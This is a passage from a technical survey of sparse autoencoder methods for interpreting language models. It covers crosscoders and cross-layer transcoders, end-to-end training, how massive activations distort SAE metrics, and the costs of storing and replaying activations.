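On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, the new method explained 78% to 86% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. Its decoder directions overlapped somewhat less. At k = 80, the average cosine similarity between a direction and its closest match was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for ordinary SAEs.

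The method preserved predictions better than ordinary SAEs when Poduval and colleagues replaced several layers in the same run. In Gemma-2-9B with k = 160, its delta loss was between 0.74 and 1.09, depending on the spacing of the layers, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. Both ranges are high because each replacement adds errors to the next SAE's input. In Pythia-1.4B, the new method was better at k = 160 and k = 320, but ordinary SAEs were better at very low k.

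The comparison favours the new method by letting it use more latents at later layers. An ordinary SAE reconstructs each layer from k latents, whereas the chain of maps also brings in latents from all the earlier selected layers. With seven selected layers in Gemma-2-9B and k = 160, the last reconstruction can use up to 1,120 latents. Both methods use the same total number of latents across layers, but the last reconstruction matters most because it overwrites the whole residual stream before the remaining blocks process it. A comparison with ordinary SAEs that have a larger k at the last layer would show how much of the advantage comes from removing predictable content.

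Results on other tests were mixed. Probing accuracy with the best single latent rose from 78.6% to 84.0% on Gemma-2-9B, but ordinary SAEs were usually better for removing a misleading association, such as a link between gender and profession, without damaging a classifier's useful information. The removed latents may have carried some of that useful information too.

### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

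Crosscoders use one set of latents to describe several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them in what they called a preliminary note. If xₗ is the activation at layer l, a basic crosscoder computes

f = σ(Σₗ Eₗxₗ + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗf + cₗ.

A feature that persists through several layers needs only one latent, and its direction can change from layer to layer because each layer has its own decoder. This design also suits features that several layers write together. Lawson and colleagues tried a similar design but abandoned it because, with one value per latent for all layers, they could not see at which layer a latent became active on a particular token.

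McDougall and colleagues' crosscoders partly avoid this problem. Each latent reads from only one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones, so information from later layers cannot affect the reconstruction of earlier ones.

Cross-layer transcoders apply the same idea to MLPs. Each latent reads an MLP's input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder to trace how the model arrives at an answer.

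The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows quickly with the number of layers. With the same number of latents at each of L layers, separate transcoders need L encoders and L decoders, while a cross-layer transcoder needs L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders, because the latents at each layer write to that layer and every later one.

| Layers | Encoders and decoders, separate | Encoders and decoders, cross-layer | Ratio |
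|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 1.75 |
| 26 (Gemma 3 1B) | 52 | 377 | 7.25 |
| 62 (Gemma 3 27B) | 124 | 2,015 | 16.25 |

McDougall and colleagues kept the growth in computation roughly linear by skipping inactive latents, but they still had to store all the weights, so they split the decoders across many devices. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For all five models, they trained crosscoders on the four layers that also have SAEs with a million latents.

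McDougall and colleagues also saved time by starting from finished single-layer SAEs, which train faster and in parallel. Simply joining these SAEs produced many latents for the same concept at different layers, which is direct evidence of repetition. To avoid this, they selected latents from the earliest layer onwards, and each time they selected one, they excluded the latents at later layers whose encoder directions best matched its decoder direction. They began training with a high L0, because the combined SAEs had many active latents, and lowered it to the target over 50,000 steps.

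The decoder directions of one crosscoder were still fairly similar to their starting values at the end of training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents approximate the crosscoder's solution well. But the directions could also have stayed near their starting values because other solutions were equally good. Training a crosscoder from random weights would help to distinguish the two explanations.

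For the prompt about an invented organisation, cross-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 1B needed fewer latents than separate transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the answer. But an account with fewer latents is not always more accurate. Suppose an early MLP maps "Lyon" to "France", and a later one maps "France" to "Paris". Separate transcoders would use a latent for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use one early latent for "Lyon" that writes "France" at the early layer and "Paris" at the later one. This lowers the sparsity penalty but hides that the model reached "Paris" through "France".

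*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this kind of error in a toy model with known logical steps, and found that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. In real language models, separate and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, but this evidence is preliminary.

### Training for the model's output

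All the methods so far train on reconstruction error. On the residual stream, this can spend latents on carried-forward content that later layers hardly use. End-to-end training instead puts the SAE's output back into the language model and penalises changes in its predictions. Braun and colleagues used the loss

L = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖f‖₁,

where y is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, ŷ is the distribution with the SAE in place, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

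This loss does not require the SAE to reproduce the original activation, so the SAE could produce a different one that leads to the same prediction through different computations in later layers. Braun and colleagues therefore also tested a version that penalises reconstruction errors at all later layers. The table compares SAEs with similar delta losses on GPT-2 Small.

| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | Delta loss |
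|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end with later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end with later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

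Both end-to-end versions needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs, or fewer. Making the ordinary SAEs wider or doubling their training data did not noticeably close the gap.

The plain end-to-end version had much larger reconstruction errors at later layers, and different random seeds led to different latents. Many sets of latents can apparently produce the same predictions, which makes it hard to claim that any one set contains the model's own features. Adding the extra penalty on later layers brought errors there close to those of ordinary SAEs and produced similar latents across seeds. At a similar L0, automated interpretability scores were no lower than for ordinary SAEs.

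End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, even on GPT-2 Small. Each step passes gradients back through every layer after the SAE, so training takes longer for early layers and large models. Braun and colleagues suggested starting from an ordinary SAE, since its latents were fairly similar to those of the end-to-end SAE with the extra penalty.

Adam Karvonen's 2025 work on end-to-end training developed this approach into a short fine-tuning phase after ordinary training. McDougall and colleagues used it on a few of their Gemma 3 SAEs and transcoders, with the loss

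L = (MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β), where α = MSE / (KL + 10⁻⁸).

MSE is the reconstruction error, and β sets how much weight the model's predictions get. The training code recalculates α at each step but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Suppose the reconstruction error is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.01. Then α is about 20, and with β = 1, reducing the divergence by 1% lowers the loss as much as reducing the reconstruction error by 1%. This balance stays the same when either quantity changes in scale, so researchers can use the same β across layers, dictionary widths and sparsity levels with less tuning. Keeping the reconstruction error in the loss also discourages the SAE from producing activations that lead to the right prediction but differ from the original.

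## Activation scale and massive activations

Lieberum and colleagues report that activation vectors at different layers and sites of the same model can differ in length by orders of magnitude. A fixed L1 penalty therefore has less effect on sparsity where vectors are longer, which may explain part of the rise in L0 across GPT-2 Small's layers. A penalty on the number of active latents weakens even more, because it does not grow with vector length. To keep the same balance between error and sparsity for vectors 10 times as long, λ has to be 10 times as large with an L1 penalty and 100 times as large with a penalty on the number of active latents. JumpReLU has a similar problem, since a threshold that removes most weak values at one site may remove almost none where all values are 10 times as large.

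### One constant for each site

The usual solution is to divide all activations at a site by a single number C. Lieberum et al. choose C so that the mean squared length becomes 1. McDougall et al. do the same, with a separate constant for each layer in their multi-layer models. He et al. instead make the mean length √n, where n is the number of dimensions. For Llama-3.1-8B, √n is 64.

Users of the finished SAE don't have to repeat this step, because the constant can move into the weights. During training, Gemma Scope's SAEs compute

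f = JumpReLU(E(x/C − c) + b), with thresholds θ

x̂ = C(Df + c).

Multiplying both the activation function's input and its thresholds by C also multiplies f by C. The SAE can therefore take x directly if we replace b with C(b − Ec), c with Cc and θ with Cθ, and leave the matrices E and D unchanged. With C = 50, a latent that had a threshold of 0.02 and a value of 0.1 during training now has a threshold of 1 and a value of 5. A transcoder's input and target can have different scales, so He and colleagues use two constants for transcoders and rescale the decoder by the ratio between them.

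Some SAEs instead divide each vector by its own length. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 do this after subtracting the average of the vector's entries. Dividing by length alone turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.6, 0.8), whereas dividing both by the same constant leaves one 10 times as long as the other. Normalising each token prevents long vectors from dominating the loss, but it also removes their length from the SAE's input. Users can't fold this division into the SAE's weights, because the divisor changes from token to token. They have to store each vector's length and multiply the reconstruction by it.

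A few extremely long vectors can distort a single scaling constant. Suppose 1% of vectors have length 1,000 and the rest have length 10. The mean length is about 20, but the root mean square is about 100. Dividing by 100 makes the ordinary vectors a tenth as long as intended and their squared errors a hundredth as large, so a penalty on the number of active latents is 100 times too strong for them. Language models produce vectors like this, most reliably at the first token of a text. Lieberum et al. and He et al. both leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

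### Why models produce massive activations

These long vectors come from massive activations, which are huge values in a few fixed dimensions at a few token positions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLPs add the huge values to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle of the network. Near the end, one or more sublayers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear after the second block's MLP and then change little in size through the middle blocks.

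An MLP can produce such large values because it multiplies two values computed from the same input. Sun and colleagues found that, in the affected dimensions, the output is roughly λ(s · h)², where h is the normalised input, s is a unit vector shared by all these dimensions, and λ is a large constant. In Llama 2 7B, h has 4,096 dimensions and a length of 64, so (s · h)² is typically about 1 if h is unrelated to s, but (0.5 × 64)² = 1,024 if their cosine similarity is 0.5. Only tokens whose h points towards s get massive activations, and they get them in all the affected dimensions at once.

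The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns it towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them later in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

Massive activations help to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to some token even when none is useful. Normalisation divides a vector with massive activations by its length, which leaves every dimension near zero except the few massive ones. The next attention layer therefore receives nearly the same input for all such tokens, and its heads can learn to use them as a default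 target.

Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models with different designs. The largest activation in the standard model was 3,818. When they let each attention layer scale down its output depending on the current token, attention sinks almost disappeared and the largest activation fell to 202. Normalising the output of each sublayer reduced the largest activation to 520, but attention sinks remained about as common as before. Neither change made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Attention sinks therefore don't require massive activations, although standard models use massive activations to produce them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier work in which massive activations did not form when attention had explicit bias parameters.

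### High explained variance, poor reconstruction

A rare value can account for most of the variance if it is large enough. If one dimension has the value 1,000 at 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere, its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If the variance in all other dimensions adds up to 300, this dimension accounts for 97% of the total variance. The first principal component (PC1) then points almost exactly along that dimension.

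Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what this does to SAEs on ten models. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 and an expansion factor of 4 on the residual stream at the middle layer, where PC1 held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If w is PC1's share, the fraction of variance unexplained splits into two parts:

FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1).

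SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. With w = 0.97, an SAE that misses 20% of the remaining variance has an FVU of 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.6%. Halving the error outside PC1 would raise the explained variance only from 99.4% to 99.7%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888%, and the SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. Their overall FVU is 0.00112 × 0.33 ≈ 0.04%, so they appear to explain 99.96% of the variance.

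The last two columns of the table compare SAEs trained from different random seeds. A latent counts as shared if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of some latent in the other SAE. The "top 50" are the 50 latents whose removal raises the model's prediction loss the most.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Top 50 shared | All live latents shared |
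|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 46.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 49.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 62.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 47.8% |
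| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 87.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 92.0% | 58.1% |

In several models, almost none of the most important latents recur, although one would expect them to recur most reliably. Llama-3.1-70B had a milder version of the problem, with 38% of its top 50 latents recurring compared with 56% overall. The effect is confined to the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, the top 150 latents are about as likely to recur as any others.

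The ranking also depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the loss used for ranking, GPT-2's top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 70% without any retraining.

### Why TopK rebuilds PC1 differently each time

Suppose a token's PC1 component has size 100 and points along v. A single latent along v can reconstruct it with a value of 100. Two latents at 60 degrees to v can do so as well. Let u be any direction perpendicular to v, and let the latents point along

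d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u and d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u.

Then 100d₁ + 100d₂ = 100v, because the parts along u cancel. TopK does not penalise the size of the values, so if k leaves room for both latents, the two solutions have the same loss. There are infinitely many choices of u, so each seed can lead to a different pair. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 latents per SAE that jointly reconstruct PC1, and at most 2.6% of them recurred with another seed. Doubling the dictionary width for GPT-2 did not change the number of these latents.

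This also explains why these latents seem so important. Removing d₁ leaves 100d₂ = 50v − 87u, which has a large component along u that the original activation did not have. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top-50 latent that lies outside PC1. In four of the affected models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its value is 100, while the pair's values sum to 200. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 latents in all eight models tested. BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU had much the same problem as TopK. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised top-50 sharing from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

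The SAEs trained with the L1 penalty had about 1,300 latents partly aligned with PC1, compared with 65 without the penalty. The example suggests there would be a single latent along PC1 instead. Most of the 1,300 latents recurred across seeds, so the penalty seems to make one shared solution preferable, even if that solution is not the simplest.

The penalty's effect also depends on the training set-up. In another group of GPT-2 runs, which differed in details such as gradient clipping, the same penalty left only 53 live latents and an L0 of 0.05. Starting TopK training with one latent along PC1 was less risky and raised top-50 sharing to 68%, but it increased the error outside PC1 from 14.9% to 16.5%.

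### Leaving tokens out

The simplest remedy is to exclude the tokens that carry massive activations. The table shows how much of the variance PC1 explains after different exclusions, with PC1 recomputed for each.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
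| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

This exclusion is enough for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.1-8B with its usual start token. Without the start token, Llama's massive activations also appear at later positions, so the exclusion hardly helps. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B have massive activations at later positions with or without a start token.

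A more general approach is to exclude all unusually long vectors. Qwen Scope, a public suite of SAEs for Qwen models, does this but doesn't give its cut-off. In Delisle and Tan's tests on Qwen3-8B, cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length each removed about 0.8% of activations at layers 7 and 18, and reduced PC1's share of the variance from over 99% to less than 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still accounted for about 95% of the variance after they removed vectors more than 10 times the median length.

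SAEs trained without these tokens also reconstruct them badly. For GPT-2, replacing the activations at every position with such an SAE's reconstructions gave a prediction loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an ordinary SAE. Anyone who inserts such an SAE into a model should therefore keep the original activations at the excluded positions.

### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Removing the PC1 component from the language model itself is not an option. When Delisle and Tan replaced it with its average value, the loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Their remedy removes PC1 only from the SAE's input:

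1. Subtract the mean activation μ and find PC1, the unit vector v.
2. Subtract each activation's component along v and train the SAE on the rest.
3. Add the exact component along v, and the mean, to the SAE's output.

If r̂ is the SAE's output, the complete reconstruction is

x̂ = μ + r̂ + (v · (x − μ))v.

This raised top-50 sharing to between 73% and 99.5% in the models where important latents had recurred less often than others. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% and delta loss fell by 44%. For the other models, the error outside PC1 fell by 0.8% to 4.9% and delta loss fell by 0.6% to 10.6%.

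The difference probably comes from how many latents PC1 had occupied. On the rare tokens with very long vectors, about 63 of an ordinary SAE's 64 active latents were partly aligned with PC1. On all other tokens, about 27 were in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. Removing PC1 frees those 27 latents in Qwen for other content.

The method passes one extra number per token around the SAE, which gives it a slight advantage over an ordinary SAE with the same k. When k was reduced to 63 to compensate, 99% of the improvement in reconstruction remained on Qwen-2.5-7B, and 68% to 80% remained on three other models. The extra number is not sparse, so the latents no longer account for the whole activation. That seems acceptable, since ordinary SAEs represent PC1 with latents that mostly change from seed to seed.

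Automated interpretability scores for the top latents rose in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy with 20-latent probes changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model. The proportion of latents shared between seeds across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the overall disagreement between seeds has other causes.

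Removing PC1 may help crosscoders more than ordinary SAEs. For a crosscoder on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 from both layers raised top-50 sharing from 3% to 93% and reduced the error outside PC1 from 35.0% to 27.4%. An ordinary SAE on the same model improved by less than 2%.

Once an SAE is trained, researchers can leave latents aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded those with a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of live latents and brought top-50 sharing to between 77.5% and 96%. They also tried to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are" by editing five latents chosen from the top 50. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking, but it worked 31.9% of the time after the exclusion and 37.5% of the time with an SAE trained without PC1. Excluding latents from the ranking doesn't change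 the reconstruction, so researchers still need to report FVU outside PC1 separately.

### Whitening and normalising each token

Whitening, which Simon and colleagues prefer for extremely low-rank activations, also stops PC1 from dominating, because it gives every principal direction the same variance. If Σ = UΛUᵀ is the covariance matrix, with principal directions in U and variances in Λ, the SAE receives

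z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ(x − μ).

Multiplying the SAE's output by UΛ^(1/2) and adding the mean restores the original scale. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. One-latent probe accuracy rose from 0.757 to 0.812 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.754 to 0.809 for TopK SAEs, while explained variance fell by about 0.04 for both types. They suggest that whitening may waste latents on directions that contain only noise, because it gives all directions equal weight.

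They also report that whitening improved ReLU SAEs by 372% on a test of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. The score rose from 0.021 to 0.098, still below the 0.141 that TopK SAEs scored without whitening. Whitening did not significantly change the TopK score.

Delisle and Tan compared whitening with the other remedies, using TopK SAEs and averaging over three seeds. The loss columns show the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations.

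| Method | GPT-2: FVU outside PC1 | GPT-2: loss | Qwen-2.5-7B: FVU outside PC1 | Qwen-2.5-7B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 13.7% | 4.114 | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| PC1 removed, k = 63 | 13.4% | 4.116 | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 4.136 | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Each token centred and normalised | 13.8% | 4.129 | 47.4% | 2.656 |

For Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening and removing PC1 work equally well, perhaps because they are nearly the same operation in this experiment. Delisle and Tan added one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to every direction's variance before rescaling, to avoid magnifying noise. The other 3,583 directions together have about 0.11% of PC1's variance, so most of them have far less variance than the amount added. Whitening therefore multiplies most of them by nearly the same factor, and its main effect is to shrink PC1.

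Normalising each token made Qwen-2.5-7B's reconstruction much worse, but it can make the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) more informative when one measures the error on the normalised vectors. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the FVU outside the first principal component was 10.9 times the overall FVU on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on the normalised ones.

### Which models and layers are affected

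Model size does not predict the problem. GPT-2 is among the worst affected models, while Gemma-2-9B is hardly affected. A plausible explanation is that Gemma 2 normalises the output of each sublayer as well as its input, the change that reduced massive activations in Sun and colleagues' experiments. This is probably not the complete explanation, because Gemma 3 also normalises MLP outputs and still has the problem. At layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, one of McDougall and colleagues' SAEs leaves 12.4% of the total variance unexplained but 27.4% of the variance outside PC1, even with special tokens excluded.

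Depth matters more. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 10% of the variance after the first block, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth. It stays above 90% until the eighth block, then falls to 64% by the last. In untrained copies of the model, it accounts for about 4% to 5% at every layer, so its dominance comes from training. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11%, and ordinary SAEs already share 96% of their top 50 latents.

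Delisle and Tan's set-up probably exaggerates the problem for large training runs. They trained on 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, split into passages of at most 128 tokens, so first positions were common. In GPT-2, about one token in 71 had a very long vector. If only one in 1,024 did and nothing else changed, PC1's share would fall from 97% to about 70%. For a public Pythia-160M SAE, they measured a PC1 share of 88% with 128-token passages, but 33% when they joined texts into passages of 2,049 tokens.

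They also tested only the residual stream. Sun and colleagues found that, in the affected dimensions, sublayers in the middle of the network usually add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations already there. SAEs on attention or MLP outputs should therefore mostly avoid the problem, except at the few sublayers that create or cancel massive activations.

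## Collecting, storing and replaying activations

To train an SAE, researchers first run text through the language model and record the activations at the chosen site for every token. They can stop the model at that layer, because later layers do not affect these activations. They then drop the activations from special tokens, shuffle the rest and pass them to the SAE in batches of a few thousand. This is easy with a small model, but with a large one, supplying activations quickly enough can be harder than training the SAE.

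### Shuffling

Activations from the same document are similar. Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 activations would cover only four passages of 1,024 tokens, and each training step would fit the SAE to four topics. Shuffling billions of activations all at once is impractical, so researchers shuffle them in parts.

Lieberum et al. shuffled activations in blocks of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would help little, but did not test this systematically. If passages are 1,024 tokens long, each block covers about a thousand passages, and a batch of 4,096 activations contains about four from each. He et al. kept a buffer in memory, drew batches from it at random, and refilled and reshuffled it whenever half was used up. About half of a passage's activations remain in the buffer at each refill, so its tokens are spread over several rounds of training.

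### How much space activations take

The storage needed for one site at one layer is

bytes = tokens × width × bytes per number.

Delisle and Tan used 5 million tokens for Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. At four bytes per number, the activations take up about 10 GB (5,000,000 × 512 × 4 bytes), which fits in the memory of many laptops. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues needed 8 billion tokens with 3,584 dimensions each, which comes to 115 TB, or about 100 TiB, at the same four bytes per number. Covering all sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models took about 17 PiB.

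Storing activations from a single site takes about 11,000 times as much space for Gemma 2 9B as for Pythia. The number of tokens accounts for a factor of 1,600 and the width for only a factor of 7, although Gemma has about 130 times as many parameters. Larger models need much more storage mainly because researchers train autoencoders on more tokens and at more layers.

### Storing or regenerating

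Instead of storing activations, a team can generate them during training and discard them after use. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storage also let them retrain SAEs whenever they wanted to try a different setting. They would prefer to generate activations during training if disk space were limited, if the disks were slow, or if they knew all the settings in advance, because many SAEs could then train on the same stream of activations.

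He and colleagues regenerated activations instead of storing them, which allowed them to train SAEs on an eight-billion-parameter model with a single A100 GPU. They estimated that storage would have required about 2 TB of disk space and a read speed of 500 MB per second. However, the language model had to process the text again for each dictionary width at the same site.

Reading speed is a problem because SAEs are shallow, which makes each training step short. A batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B is 59 MB. Using eight TPU chips, Lieberum and colleagues could train an SAE with 131,072 latents on one batch in 45 milliseconds. The disks have to deliver 1.3 GB per second to keep up with this one SAE. Several SAEs with different sparsity settings would need several times as much.

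They let all SAEs for one site and layer share the same disk reads. Several servers each read one slice of the data into a buffer, and the training jobs request batches from these buffers. If a job falls behind, the servers can go through the data again and supply the batches it missed. SAEs that train at different speeds therefore get somewhat different data in a different order, so small differences between these SAEs don't necessarily come from their settings.

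### Training on the same activations again

Storage requirements fall if the SAE can train on a smaller set of activations several times. Small studies often do this anyway. Delisle and Tan trained for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations. That is 82 million activations in total, or about 16 passes over their 5 million tokens.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured how far activations can be reused in training. They trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs with k = 32 on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using web text. The runs covered every combination of four dictionary widths, three training budgets and eight buffer sizes. The budget is the number of activations the SAE trains on, counting repeats, and the buffer is the number of different activations. Buffers ranged from the full budget, with no repetition, down to 1/128 of it, with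 128 passes.

Very small buffers did badly. With a budget of 128 million and a buffer of one million, an autoencoder with 16,000 latents explained 58.0% of the variance in new text, compared with 63.9% without repetition. Results improved quickly as the buffer grew, then levelled off. The table shows the smallest tested buffer that came within half a percentage point of the best result, with the number of passes in brackets.

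| Latents | Budget of 128 million | Budget of 640 million | Budget of 1.28 billion | Best variance explained at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million (16) | 20 million (32) | 20 million (64) | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 16 million (8) | 40 million (16) | 40 million (32) | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 16 million (8) | 80 million (8) | 80 million (16) | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 16 million (8) | 80 million (8) | 160 million (8) | 72.0% |

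Replay divides the storage needed by the number of passes, so it reduces storage by a factor of 8 to 64. At the largest budget, the narrowest dictionary needs 153 GiB instead of 9.54 TiB, and each doubling of the width doubles the buffer. For the three narrower dictionaries, the buffer is the same at budgets of 640 million and 1.28 billion, so the longer run needs more passes but no more data. The 2 TB that He and colleagues wanted to avoid storing would hold about 240 million Llama activations, more than any buffer in the table.

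The savings depend on how close the result must be to the best. To come within a quarter of a percentage point, the widest dictionary needs 160 million activations at the 640-million budget, which saves only a factor of four. Koriagin and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences this small may partly be noise.

Replay reduces compute by a smaller factor than it reduces storage, because the SAE still trains for the full budget. If generating an activation takes four times as much compute as training on it, 32 passes over the same activations reduce total compute by a factor of 32 × (4 + 1) / (4 + 32) ≈ 4.4. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

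### What a repeated activation is worth

With U different activations and a budget of N, the SAE repeats each activation R = N/U − 1 times after its first use. Koriagin and colleagues assume that the value of further passes shrinks exponentially. The effective number of activations is then

N_eff = U [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))],

where R\* determines how soon repetition stops helping. If R is much smaller than R\*, N_eff is close to N, so repeated activations are almost as good as fresh ones. If R is much larger, N_eff levels off at U(1 + R\*). They fitted the variance explained, EV, with

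EV = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477)

R\* = 103.3 D^(−0.526).

The formula reproduces the measurements if D is the dictionary width in thousands and N_eff is in millions. R\* is about 17 for 32,000 latents but only 8 for 128,000, so wider dictionaries gain less from repetition.

With 32,000 latents and a training budget of 1.28 billion activations, reusing a buffer of 40 million activations is equivalent to training on about 600 million fresh ones. The formula predicts a loss of 0.6 percentage points compared with training without repetition. A buffer of 10 million is equivalent to about 177 million fresh activations, and the predicted loss rises to 2.3 points.

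The formula is a useful summary but too imprecise to be the only basis for choosing a buffer. Its typical error is 0.48 percentage points, nearly as large as the half point that defines the plateau. In 6 of the 12 combinations of width and budget, it gave a buffer twice as large as the one indicated by the measurements. Erring toward a larger buffer is safe, but the formula may not err that way on other models, so a short pilot run is a better guide.

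The plateau itself appeared in all the other settings they tried, including layers 5 and 25 of Llama-3.1-8B and the middle layers of three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With 32,000 latents and a budget of 640 million, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs needed 40 million activations, just like BatchTopK. Python code also needed 40 million, while mathematical text needed 80 million. None of these experiments covered attention or MLP outputs.

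### Interpretability and individual latents

Good reconstruction does not guarantee equally good latents. Koriagin and colleagues ran SAEBench tests on the SAEs with up to 64,000 latents from the 640-million budget. Buffer size hardly affected sparse-probing accuracy. Automated interpretability scores were high throughout, but with 32,000 latents they came close to their best value only with a buffer of 160 million activations, four times the recommended size.

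Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one already covers the case. For example, a latent for animals may not fire on "dog" if the latent for dogs includes the animal direction. With 32,000 and 64,000 latents, absorption increased as the buffer grew, so more diverse data did not always improve absorption scores. This may be because absorption reduces the number of latents needed per token, so an SAE that meets its training objective better may absorb more.

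Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that more data did not reliably reduce absorption. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction at 25 and 50 million was very close to that at 500 million, but many latents differed. They matched each latent with a counterpart in the 500-million SAE and counted it as shared if the pair's encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

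| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

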